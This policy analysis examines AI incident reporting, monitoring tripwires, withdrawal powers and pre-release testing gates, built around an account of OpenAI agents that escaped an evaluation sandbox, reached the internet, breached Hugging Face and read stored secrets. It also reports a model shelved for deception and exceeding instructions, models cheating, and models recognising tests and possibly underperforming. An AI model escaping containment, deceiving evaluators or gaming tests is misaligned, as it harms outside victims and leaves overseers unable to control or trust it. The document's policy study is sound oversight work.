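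Before the incident, OpenAI had such monitors on many of its major training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the investigation. Still, monitoring has an advantage over most safeguards in this kind of test, because it need not reduce the ability the test is meant to measure.

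The tripwire could also have been an event, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission. That tripwire would have gone off around 26 May if the internal team had passed on what it saw. The company would then have had to pause the affected work until someone had explained and closed the breach.

Under OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Previously, they needed a reason to stop. The alert on 27 June was genuine, and the on-call staff had traced it to the right evaluation. If it had counted as severe under the new rule, they would have had to pause the run two weeks before the intrusion.

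The monitoring tool raised its final alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43, the agents got into an OpenAI system and read 956 stored secrets. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. Under a 30-minute rule, they would have stopped the run about two hours before the break-in, provided the alert reached a person at once and counted as severe.

A pause is not enough if the company restarts too soon. OpenAI stopped the affected service on 5 July, fixed the problems it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet within about a day. Requiring a check before the restart would have been sensible, but it might not have found every flaw. OpenAI had tested and validated the original sandbox, and the agents still got out through flaws that nobody knew about.

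Event tripwires also take a lot of time away from testing. If each of the 80 or more losses of control that California's lawsuit mentions had stopped one evaluation for two days, as happened in early July, OpenAI would have lost at least 160 days of testing across all its runs. That may be reasonable for a model that can attack other companies, but it would be excessive if most of the cases were trivial. A workable rule needs severity levels, and somebody has to assign them correctly under pressure.

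### Would SB 1047 have applied?

Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident because the bill had several triggers. In July he had told KQED that SB 53 was a strong law but that the work was not finished. He was running for Congress at the time.

He is probably right that parts of SB 1047 would have applied. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill required developers to have a safety protocol before training, so one would have been in place before the first signs appeared. The bill also required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including some cases in which a model acted without a user's request, but only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would therefore have faced much the same question as under SB 53, with a shorter deadline.

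The bill's ban on risky use would have been less helpful. It prohibited uses that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm but exempted use solely for training or reasonable evaluation, according to a summary on the legislative database LegiPlex. OpenAI was evaluating its models when they broke out. A prosecutor could have argued that an evaluation without adequate monitoring was not "reasonable", but only after the intrusion.

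The required shutdown capability would not have made much difference either. OpenAI could already stop its evaluations, but it chose not to on 27 June and began to do so within hours on 19 July. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thinks the mandatory audits and the duty to take extra precautions matter more. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI monitored its coding agents more closely than its hacking tests. But the bill required only one audit a year, starting in 2026, so the first might not have taken place before July.

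Wiener's claim is therefore much stronger if "covered" means that SB 1047 would have imposed duties on OpenAI than if it means that the bill would have prevented the attack. The bill's best chance of preventing the attack was the protocol it required before training, but OpenAI would have written that protocol itself, at a time when it trusted its sandbox.

### Weeks of signs

The incident raises doubts about relying on reports. None of the duties now in force would have produced a useful warning, and OpenAI's own staff, who could see far more than any official, did not recognise what was happening for almost two months.

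The intrusion also complicates the case for fixing safeguards in advance. OpenAI had a sandbox, restrictions on internet access and a monitoring tool before the attack. The sandbox failed, but the monitoring tool worked on Saturday 27 June, and the people who received its alert understood where the activity came from but misjudged what it meant. A stricter law could have required all three safeguards and still left that judgment to the same people.

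The danger was also not sudden for everybody. OpenAI's later analysis found that unauthorised communication and complex cheating had become more common over the course of a training run, so a company that examined its training records every week could in principle have seen the trend. For an official who reads a quarterly summary, however, the agents moved fast, going from their first unauthorised internet access to breaking into another company in 46 days.

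Part of the problem was that different people held different pieces of the evidence. One team had seen the agents' messages and internet access in May, and the staff who investigated the June alert also knew about the messages. The leaders of the July response apparently knew about neither the messages nor the internet access. A rule requiring staff to report every loss of control to one internal team might have brought this evidence together. More frequent reports to the government would not have done so, because the people writing them could not have included what they did not know. OpenAI is now writing a protocol that specifies which behaviour staff must escalate, who must respond, and who may stop or restart a run.

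OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how much blame this deserves. The technical report concludes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary published the same day uses "should". Nobody outside the company has settled which is right. OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had responded. They could examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local, or a shorter one starting on 7 July, according to Fortune. Both periods exclude the team's observation in May.

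This limits how firmly one can blame misreading. If a manager learned of the May observation and decided to carry on to keep to the schedule, incentives caused the failure, and clearer escalation rules would do less to fix it. California's lawsuit may produce better evidence. The Next Web reported that by late August, Alabama's attorney general had also subpoenaed OpenAI and 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents.

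### Other companies' disclosures

In the weeks after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. Mission Local reports that Reuters later tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed attack in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

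These disclosures make it unlikely that the July intrusion was an isolated event at one careless company. They also suggest that publicity prompted companies to search their records, or at least to publish what they already knew. Voluntary disclosures cannot show how many other cases there have been. As KQED noted in July, silence from the remaining developers does not mean their models have stayed inside their sandboxes.

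### GovAI's seven recommendations

Two of the seven recommendations in Zaheed Kara's GovAI brief would have changed when a report was due. One would extend mandatory reporting to near misses, and the other would cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. California would have needed both for its law to cover the warnings of May and June, because a rule that counted near misses only after release would still have excluded them.

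The brief also recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator, which could have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery. If OpenAI had recognised its agents on 16 July, it could have stopped them before they got into its own cloud systems on the 19th. Better tracing may be the most useful improvement for victims, who usually want to know immediately whom to contact, though it would not have prevented the original break-in.

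GovAI makes three further recommendations for after an incident or near miss: independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and plans to fix the failures, with checks that companies carry out the plans and share the lessons. An independent investigator could have asked the questions that METR and Redwood agreed not to pursue. The preserved data would matter most in this case, because an investigator who started in August could reconstruct a decision made in May only if someone had kept the records.

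Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants to go further and make companies publish the records of what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Publishing them would let outsiders check a company's account. It could also reveal working attack methods, so the fullest version should probably go to investigators first.

The remaining recommendation is to pilot a safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Hoefer explains that a report recording what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff as to another developer. California, for example, sued OpenAI less than three months after the company published its chronology. But a broad safe harbour could have protected a company that ignored its own alerts. A better one would protect the contents of a prompt report without excusing the conduct it describes.

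If every near miss became reportable, officials would also have to find the important ones. OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control would alone produce a substantial number of reports. The Carnegie study by Ziosi and colleagues lists how to triage incident information among the choices that California must make early. The failure inside OpenAI in this case was one of triage, and a small state office would not necessarily do better.

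### What OpenAI asked for

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. The change would require developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law.

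The monitoring duty is the best part of the proposal because it applies before detection, when reporting deadlines do not, and covers the stage at which the first signs appeared. But OpenAI defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. An agent that takes over the company's own test systems would count only if someone judged that it could go on to attack an outsider. OpenAI's staff got that judgement wrong in June. A definition based on a breach of the developer's own controls, like the federal one, would not require that judgement.

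OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the matter. One executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller competitors might find it harder to absorb the cost of such safeguards. This cost is a reason to limit the duty to models with dangerous abilities, but it hardly justifies leaving capable agents unmonitored because their developer is small.

### Bills in Congress and California

On 25 June, 16 days before the intrusion, House members introduced a bill that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026)). Because this requirement is based on what a model can do, it could in principle produce a report before any near miss. But OpenAI was still running the hacking evaluation when the agents broke out, so a report that waited for the final result would have come too late.

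Two more House bills followed on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Three of its four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, so it comes closer than SB 53 to a rule whose deadline could have run from the events of May or June.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to throttle or shut down a model. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's reporting duty applies only outside red-teaming and other structured testing. OpenAI's models broke out during a structured test, so the bill would not have required a report of the attack. The draft was dated 13 July, three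 days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may explain why the bill does not cover it.

In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that went beyond reporting requirements. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December.

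In addition to the emergency shutdown power that California recommended in November, the state's lawmakers now want to place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). An auditor working in OpenAI's offices might have heard about the internet access in May without waiting for a report. That could have made a difference only if the auditor had been able to reach someone with the authority to stop the run.

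## Review after release and the power to withdraw a model

In review after release, a company or regulator monitors how people use a model, retests it periodically, and restricts or removes it if it proves too dangerous. A restriction might limit the model to approved customers or switch off some of its tools. EU product law distinguishes between withdrawing a product, which stops further supply, and recalling it, which means getting back or disabling the copies customers already have.

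A company can withdraw its own model whenever it likes, but few authorities can force it to.

### Who can order a withdrawal

The European Commission has the clearest powers and exercises them through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand information from makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

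On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

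The office has started with a much milder power, the formal request for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first requests on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. The office does not appear to have restricted or recalled any model so far.

The office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other companies' models. It needs them because it can review only the problems it knows about. Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, so he may have been objecting to how late they heard.

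The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A team that small will probably have to rely on companies and outside testers for most of its evidence.

American officials have weaker powers. California officials would have to persuade a court to halt a model, and Congress has not passed any of the bills that would let the federal government order a halt.

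### What a withdrawal can undo

A problem discovered after a model's release is most useful to know about if someone can still reverse the release. When a model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can change or remove it for everyone within hours or days. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the model had become absurdly flattering and praised even bad ideas. According to OpenAI, it finished rolling out the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about a day.

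OpenAI could move that fast because it still had the old version and the fault was obvious to ordinary users. A fault known only to a few attackers could take much longer to discover, because they have good reason to keep it secret.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. A regulator may be able to make websites remove the download, but it cannot reach the copies on private computers, so no one can ever fully recall the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that labs also cannot enforce guardrails once people have downloaded the weights.

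*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes an extreme case from June, when researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. Withdrawing the model would not stop such a worm, because the worm does not depend on the developer's computers.

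A takedown still has some effect. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies, which can stop offering those models.

Harm a model has already caused may continue after the model is withdrawn. After the July intrusion, OpenAI could replace the stored secrets its agents had read, but if a criminal had downloaded Hugging Face's private code, nobody could have made it secret again.

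Review after release works best against harm that builds up gradually from a model its developer still controls. Suppose a hosted model would cause the same amount of harm every day for a year. Reviewers find the problem on day 60, and the developer withdraws the model on day 62, which prevents 83% of the year's harm. If the weights are public and 70% of the misuse continues on private copies, withdrawal prevents only 25%. If the harm is a single catastrophe on day 40, withdrawal comes too late to prevent any of it.

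### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, usually reach a new level of ability before open models do, so if officials discover a danger in one, they may have some time before anyone can download an equally capable model.

Open-weight models trail publicly available closed models by about three months in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open model's score on a common index. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December no open model had beaten it, so the delay had grown to 93 days. The delay grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so any single measurement depends heavily on its date.

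Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time-horizon data to estimate a delay of about 4.4 months. Mozilla promotes open models, but its estimate is longer than Raschka's.

Open models seem to be further behind in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

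In October, the newer GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, about level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 162, and the best closed models had since reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model released in June, on three new simulated networks. Kimi's weights were released about five months after Mythos 5, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

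All these estimates count from a closed model's release. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If they did, the full delay between the first model with an ability and the first open model with it is longer than estimated, but outsiders can use the extra time only if the company tells them about the ability.

### What defenders can do with the delay

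Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an equally good model without safeguards. Software makers are already fixing far more flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that major suppliers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month.

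The delay before an equally capable open model appears starts when the closed model is released, not when somebody recognises what it can do. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by the end of September, and AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December. If an equally capable open model follows four to seven months after Astra's release, a defender who waited for those results has at most two to five months left. OpenAI's high rating for Astra's cyber risk gave an earlier but less specific warning.

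A fix also protects nobody until people install it. A large software company may patch its products within days, while a small hospital may run the old version for years. The organisations slowest to update gain little from a delay of a few months.

The delay is not guaranteed to last, because it depends on how quickly open developers improve their models and when they publish the weights. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the gap in hacking ability had already narrowed by July, which AISI warned would leave defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. Someone who steals the weights of a closed model, or buys access to it from an illegal reseller, does not have to wait.

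The delay therefore gives people warning, but it offers protection only if they use it. A regulator could make it more useful by deciding beforehand who must be told about a dangerous ability in a closed model and which systems to patch first.

### What only real use reveals

Suppose a model fails dangerously once in every million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of producing the failure. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day will produce about 100 such failures daily, and some users will probably notice.

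After release, people use a model in ways that testers never thought of, and new tools can bring out abilities that it did not show in the laboratory. The GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Within days, ordinary users had made the problem obvious.

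On 24 November the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about attackers who use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI models carry out much of an attack on their own. The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Developers originally designed the frameworks to help organisations test their own defences, but attackers combined them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack that compromised the European Commission.

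A laboratory could have measured how well each model hacks, but it could not have told officials which framework criminals would adopt, how cheaply they would obtain a model, or how many organisations had left old weaknesses open. The attackers exploited only old weaknesses, and the NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The rise seems to have come mainly from speed and low cost, so a test designed to find new kinds of attack could have missed it.

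Even so, on 3 November, when the NCSC launched its annual report, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later the agency described an increase going back to September. The two statements may not refer to exactly the same attacks, but together they suggest that detection took up to about two months. These attacks were relatively easy to detect, and the NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

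The NCSC's account relied on attack reports from organisations in several sectors. A developer can watch for misuse of a model it hosts, but it cannot see what people do with downloaded weights. Matias and Zhang therefore argue that incident reporting should cover the whole supply chain, including companies that deploy models. This would help with open models in particular, because a business that runs one on its own servers may be the only party with records of what the model did.

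Matias and Zhang also warn that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading testers and incident investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. Even with more data from real use, reviewers will need evidence that does not depend on a model's own account of its actions, such as independently kept network logs.

### Models that never reach the market

Review after release does not cover models that a company keeps internal. These models have no outside users to complain about them, and a regulator cannot withdraw them from the market because they were never released. They may also be stronger than anything the company sells.

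The EU's powers may start slightly before release, since Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models at that stage. But a model that a company builds only for its own researchers may still fall outside the AI Act.

The July intrusion shows that withdrawing a released model can leave much of the danger in place. The AI Office's enforcement powers began about two weeks after OpenAI stopped the agents. If they had begun earlier, the obvious target for a withdrawal order would have been GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that played a smaller part in the attack. Withdrawing Sol would not have stopped the research model that carried out most of the attack and was still running inside OpenAI.

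## Testing as a condition of release

Unlike a withdrawal order, which applies to a model that people already use, a release gate bars a company from releasing a model until the model has passed stated tests or met other conditions.

A report due at release can resemble a release gate, since the company may run the same tests for both. Suppose a test a week before launch shows that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. A reporting rule would let the company launch on schedule if it published that result accurately, while a gate would require it to first fix the problem or convince whoever controls the gate that the risk is acceptable.

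### Which rules can stop a release

| Rule | What the company must do first | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| State transparency report | Publish a summary of its risk assessments, at the latest on launch day | Nobody, unless the release breaks the company's own framework |
| EU model report | Send the AI Office a report justifying the risks | The company; the AI Office need not approve the launch |
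| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Test the model, add safeguards and judge the remaining risk | The company, or a court if the attorney general sued |
| Company policy | Whatever the policy requires | The company's managers |

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have banned the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. The company would have judged the risk itself, without needing an official's approval to release the model, and the attorney general could have challenged a bad judgement in court.

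The EU's Code of Practice is weaker. Before a signatory puts one of the most capable models on the European market, it must send the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, but it does not have to wait for an answer. If the report alarms an official, the office can restrict the model, probably after the launch.

California's transparency report cannot by itself stop a model's release. But if a large company promises in its framework never to release a model above a certain level of risk, the state can enforce that promise, at least until the company rewrites it.

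From January 2027, Illinois will bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. To meet this condition, a developer only has to file paperwork. The penalty for companies with annual revenue above $500 million is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

### From access to appeal

If a model's release depends on outside testing, the testers first need access to the model. The EU Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days before release. They may also need a version with minimal safeguards, the model's written reasoning, earlier test results and enough computing power.

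Four weeks is long enough to run existing tests and follow up some surprises, since METR needs one to two weeks for one of its standard evaluations. But four weeks is far too short to build a hard new test such as Zero Energy, which took AISI five months. Testers therefore have to prepare before they know what the model can do.

Four weeks is also long compared with the gaps between releases. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, released two more GPT-6 models later that month and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). At that pace, testers who spent four weeks on every model would fall behind with just one company. The Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models reduces this workload.

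If the company keeps training during those four weeks, the testers will have examined a model that no customer ever uses. An ability that doubles every four months grows by about 17% in four weeks. The company should therefore freeze the model or have it retested after any material change. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends that government agencies require such retests for the frontier systems they buy.

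The choice of test can decide whether a model passes. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed the practical work. A release test based on written protocols might have blocked a model that would have passed one based on laboratory work. CSIS therefore wants each test to specify a harmful outcome, who is trying to cause it and what resources they already have.

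A rule that requires testing before release also needs a standard of proof. It can allow a model's release unless testers find a danger, or block it until the company shows that the risk is acceptably low. Under the first standard, the company benefits from poor tests because they find little. The second gives the company a reason to pay for good tests, but it may never be able to show that the risk is low enough.

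In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the US government should be able to block a release after an outside assessment, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Private testers may go easy on developers who choose and pay them. Illinois's ban on audit fees that depend on the findings would help, though testers might still be lenient in the hope of repeat business.

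The rule should also cover what happens if the decision-maker misses the deadline. An understaffed office will let models through unexamined if a missed deadline counts as approval, and can hold up a harmless model for months if it counts as refusal.

Finally, a company needs a quick way to appeal a decision to block its model. Amodei asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and proposed limiting the government's blocking power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Written reasons and a short deadline would make an appeal useful. The reviewers would need to see the test results in private, because the results may contain working attack methods, and the model would have to stay unreleased during the appeal.

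### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without asking for further directions.

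Gangwar reports that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at doing tasks without human help. Its faults would therefore have mattered most in the work it was meant for, where nobody would be watching each step.

The decision shows that a company can keep to a voluntary release condition even when a launch is only weeks away. It seems to have set OpenAI back only modestly, because the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so it could decide differently next time. It confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it.

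The stated grounds concern how the model tended to behave, not what it was able to do. A rule that required testing only for dangerous abilities before release might have allowed GPT-6.1 Astra, particularly if it scored close to GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. To catch such a model, lawmakers would have to require tests for deception and for whether a model stays within its instructions.

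According to Ray, Jain also said that OpenAI wanted to work safely when developing models internally as well as when releasing them to users. Cancelling a release protects users, but it does not by itself restrict what the company's own staff do with the model.

### What a pass can prove

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, at least in that setting, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt, too few attempts or poor tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one.

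The main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, it exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts. An official relying on the original test would have passed the model because it seemed bad at hacking.

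Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about testing for misuse by people. Testers only have to find what an attacker could get out of a model, not everything it could do. They can have advantages over attackers, such as versions of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. They lose those advantages if the company publishes the weights or someone steals them. A hostile state may also have more money and expertise than the testers.

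Their conclusion is more pessimistic for models that act on their own, because such a model might use abilities that testers failed to bring out. It might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs than before that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

Requiring models to pass safety tests before release can reduce risk considerably, even if the tests are imperfect. Suppose 20 of every 100 new models have a certain dangerous ability, and the tests detect it in 70% of those models, with no false alarms. The requirement would block 14 dangerous models and allow the release of 86, six of them dangerous. About 7% of the models that pass would be dangerous, compared with 20% of all models before testing.

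A second team that caught 70% of the remaining cases would cut the share to about 2%. But it would have to use different methods, because two teams with the same scaffolding tend to miss the same models. The calculation also depends on the detection rate, which nobody knows for a new kind of danger.

A failed safety test is a strong reason to stop a release, but a pass is only a moderate reason to go ahead. Barnett and Thiergart write that tests can show "the latest point at which action must be taken". A company whose model passes should still limit early access, watch how people use the model and retest it when better tools appear.

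### Danger before the gate

A company may never release its most dangerous model, in which case a test required only before release would not apply to it. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to Axios, many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

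A strict gate could add to this problem. A company that cannot sell a model can still profit by using it to write code and design the next one. The better the model is at research, the more attractive this becomes. The gate would then protect the public from misuse by customers while the company kept using the model internally, possibly with fewer safeguards than a public product would have.

A test just before release may come too late, depending on the danger. For criminal misuse, a thorough test at the end of training can be early enough, provided nobody steals the weights first. But if the risk is that the model will escape, Barnett and Thiergart warn that training and internal use could already lead to disaster, for example if the model got past the company's security and copied its weights to an unmonitored server. The Hugging Face intrusion was a milder case of danger from models that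 a company was still testing.

### Amodei's plan to move the gate earlier

Amodei's June proposal centred on release. By September he had concluded that companies also had to slow down. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up with the models' abilities. In November he set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The table follows Parekh's summary in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026).

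| Principle | When it first applies | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | When training or internal use starts | Nothing directly |
| Testing by the government or licensed testers | During development | Internal training or release |
| Evaluators inside the company | Throughout | Nothing directly, but officials could learn of a danger sooner |
| A waiting period | When training ends | Use of a much stronger model to improve the next one |
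| Capability thresholds | Before training or deployment | Models without matching gains in safety and security |

The power to block training does the most to move oversight earlier. Under the June proposal, a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally indefinitely, provided it never tried to release it. Under the November plan, an outside tester's findings could stop the training itself. The risk assessments apply just as early, but they have no force without that power. The capability thresholds are a form of if-then commitment.

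The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, in an arrangement modeled on bank supervision. They could notice problems that the scheduled tests weren't designed to find, so those problems would be detected sooner. Anthropic has already begun working with some such evaluators.

The waiting period restricts only one internal use of a model, helping to build its successor. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days for a much stronger model. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, during which staff may still use the model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between the two figures as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

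If a company finished training a model on 1 March, the 14-day wait would end on 15 March, a 60-day wait on 30 April and a 90-day wait on 30 May. Fourteen days is half the four weeks that the EU Code recommends for outside testers, and barely enough for one of METR's standard evaluations. Sixty days would leave about a month after testing to study the results and decide what to do. But the wait ends on schedule whatever the tests find, so it is a safeguard only if somebody can extend it.

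It also does not restrict other internal uses. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation, and a company would probably run that kind of test during the wait.

Gould and Bostock (2026) object in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the wait would not slow progress much. They added the wait to a forecasting model of how AI could speed up its own development. In this model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Research continued during the wait with the previous AI model, which was only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped that slowing down could add a year or two.

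This is a serious objection to the wait as a way to slow research, though the exact figures depend on a forecast that nobody can check yet. The objection matters less if the purpose is to give testers time with each new model, because sixty days of testing can be valuable even if the company's research hardly slows down.

Anthropic has also set some conditions voluntarily. It pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and delayed the start of training for its next one from November to at least January. According to Parekh, it has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic may extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security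 by January. Amodei describes the measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

### Delay and error

Testing gates delay releases. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Customers wait longer for useful models, and so do the people who would use them to find and fix software flaws. If equally capable open models arrive four to seven months after a closed one, a four-week gate could use up a sizeable part of the defenders' head start.

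A company that must complete testing before release could still give trusted defenders early access while testers examine the model. CSIS recommends controlled access for models with strong hacking skills, and secure access for defenders. Early access raises the risk of leaks and misuse, but by much less than a full release would.

A testing requirement can also hold back safe models or let dangerous ones through. Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it could create false confidence about smaller models. This is a good argument against relying on size alone, but a weaker one against requiring tests before release, because a law could also cover any model that does well on a cheap screening test. Newsom later signed SB 53, which also selects models and companies by size but imposes much lighter duties.

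Amodei used to share part of the worry about error. In the June essay, he wrote that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that a detailed law in 2023 or 2024 would probably have targeted the wrong risks. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws first. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, citing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. His argument is persuasive for hacking, where testers can watch a model break into a realistic network, but less persuasive for biological weapons, where written and laboratory tests give conflicting results.

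### China and regulatory capture

If only American companies have to test their models before release, Chinese companies may catch up. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A four-week testing period would use up 8% to 15% of that lead.

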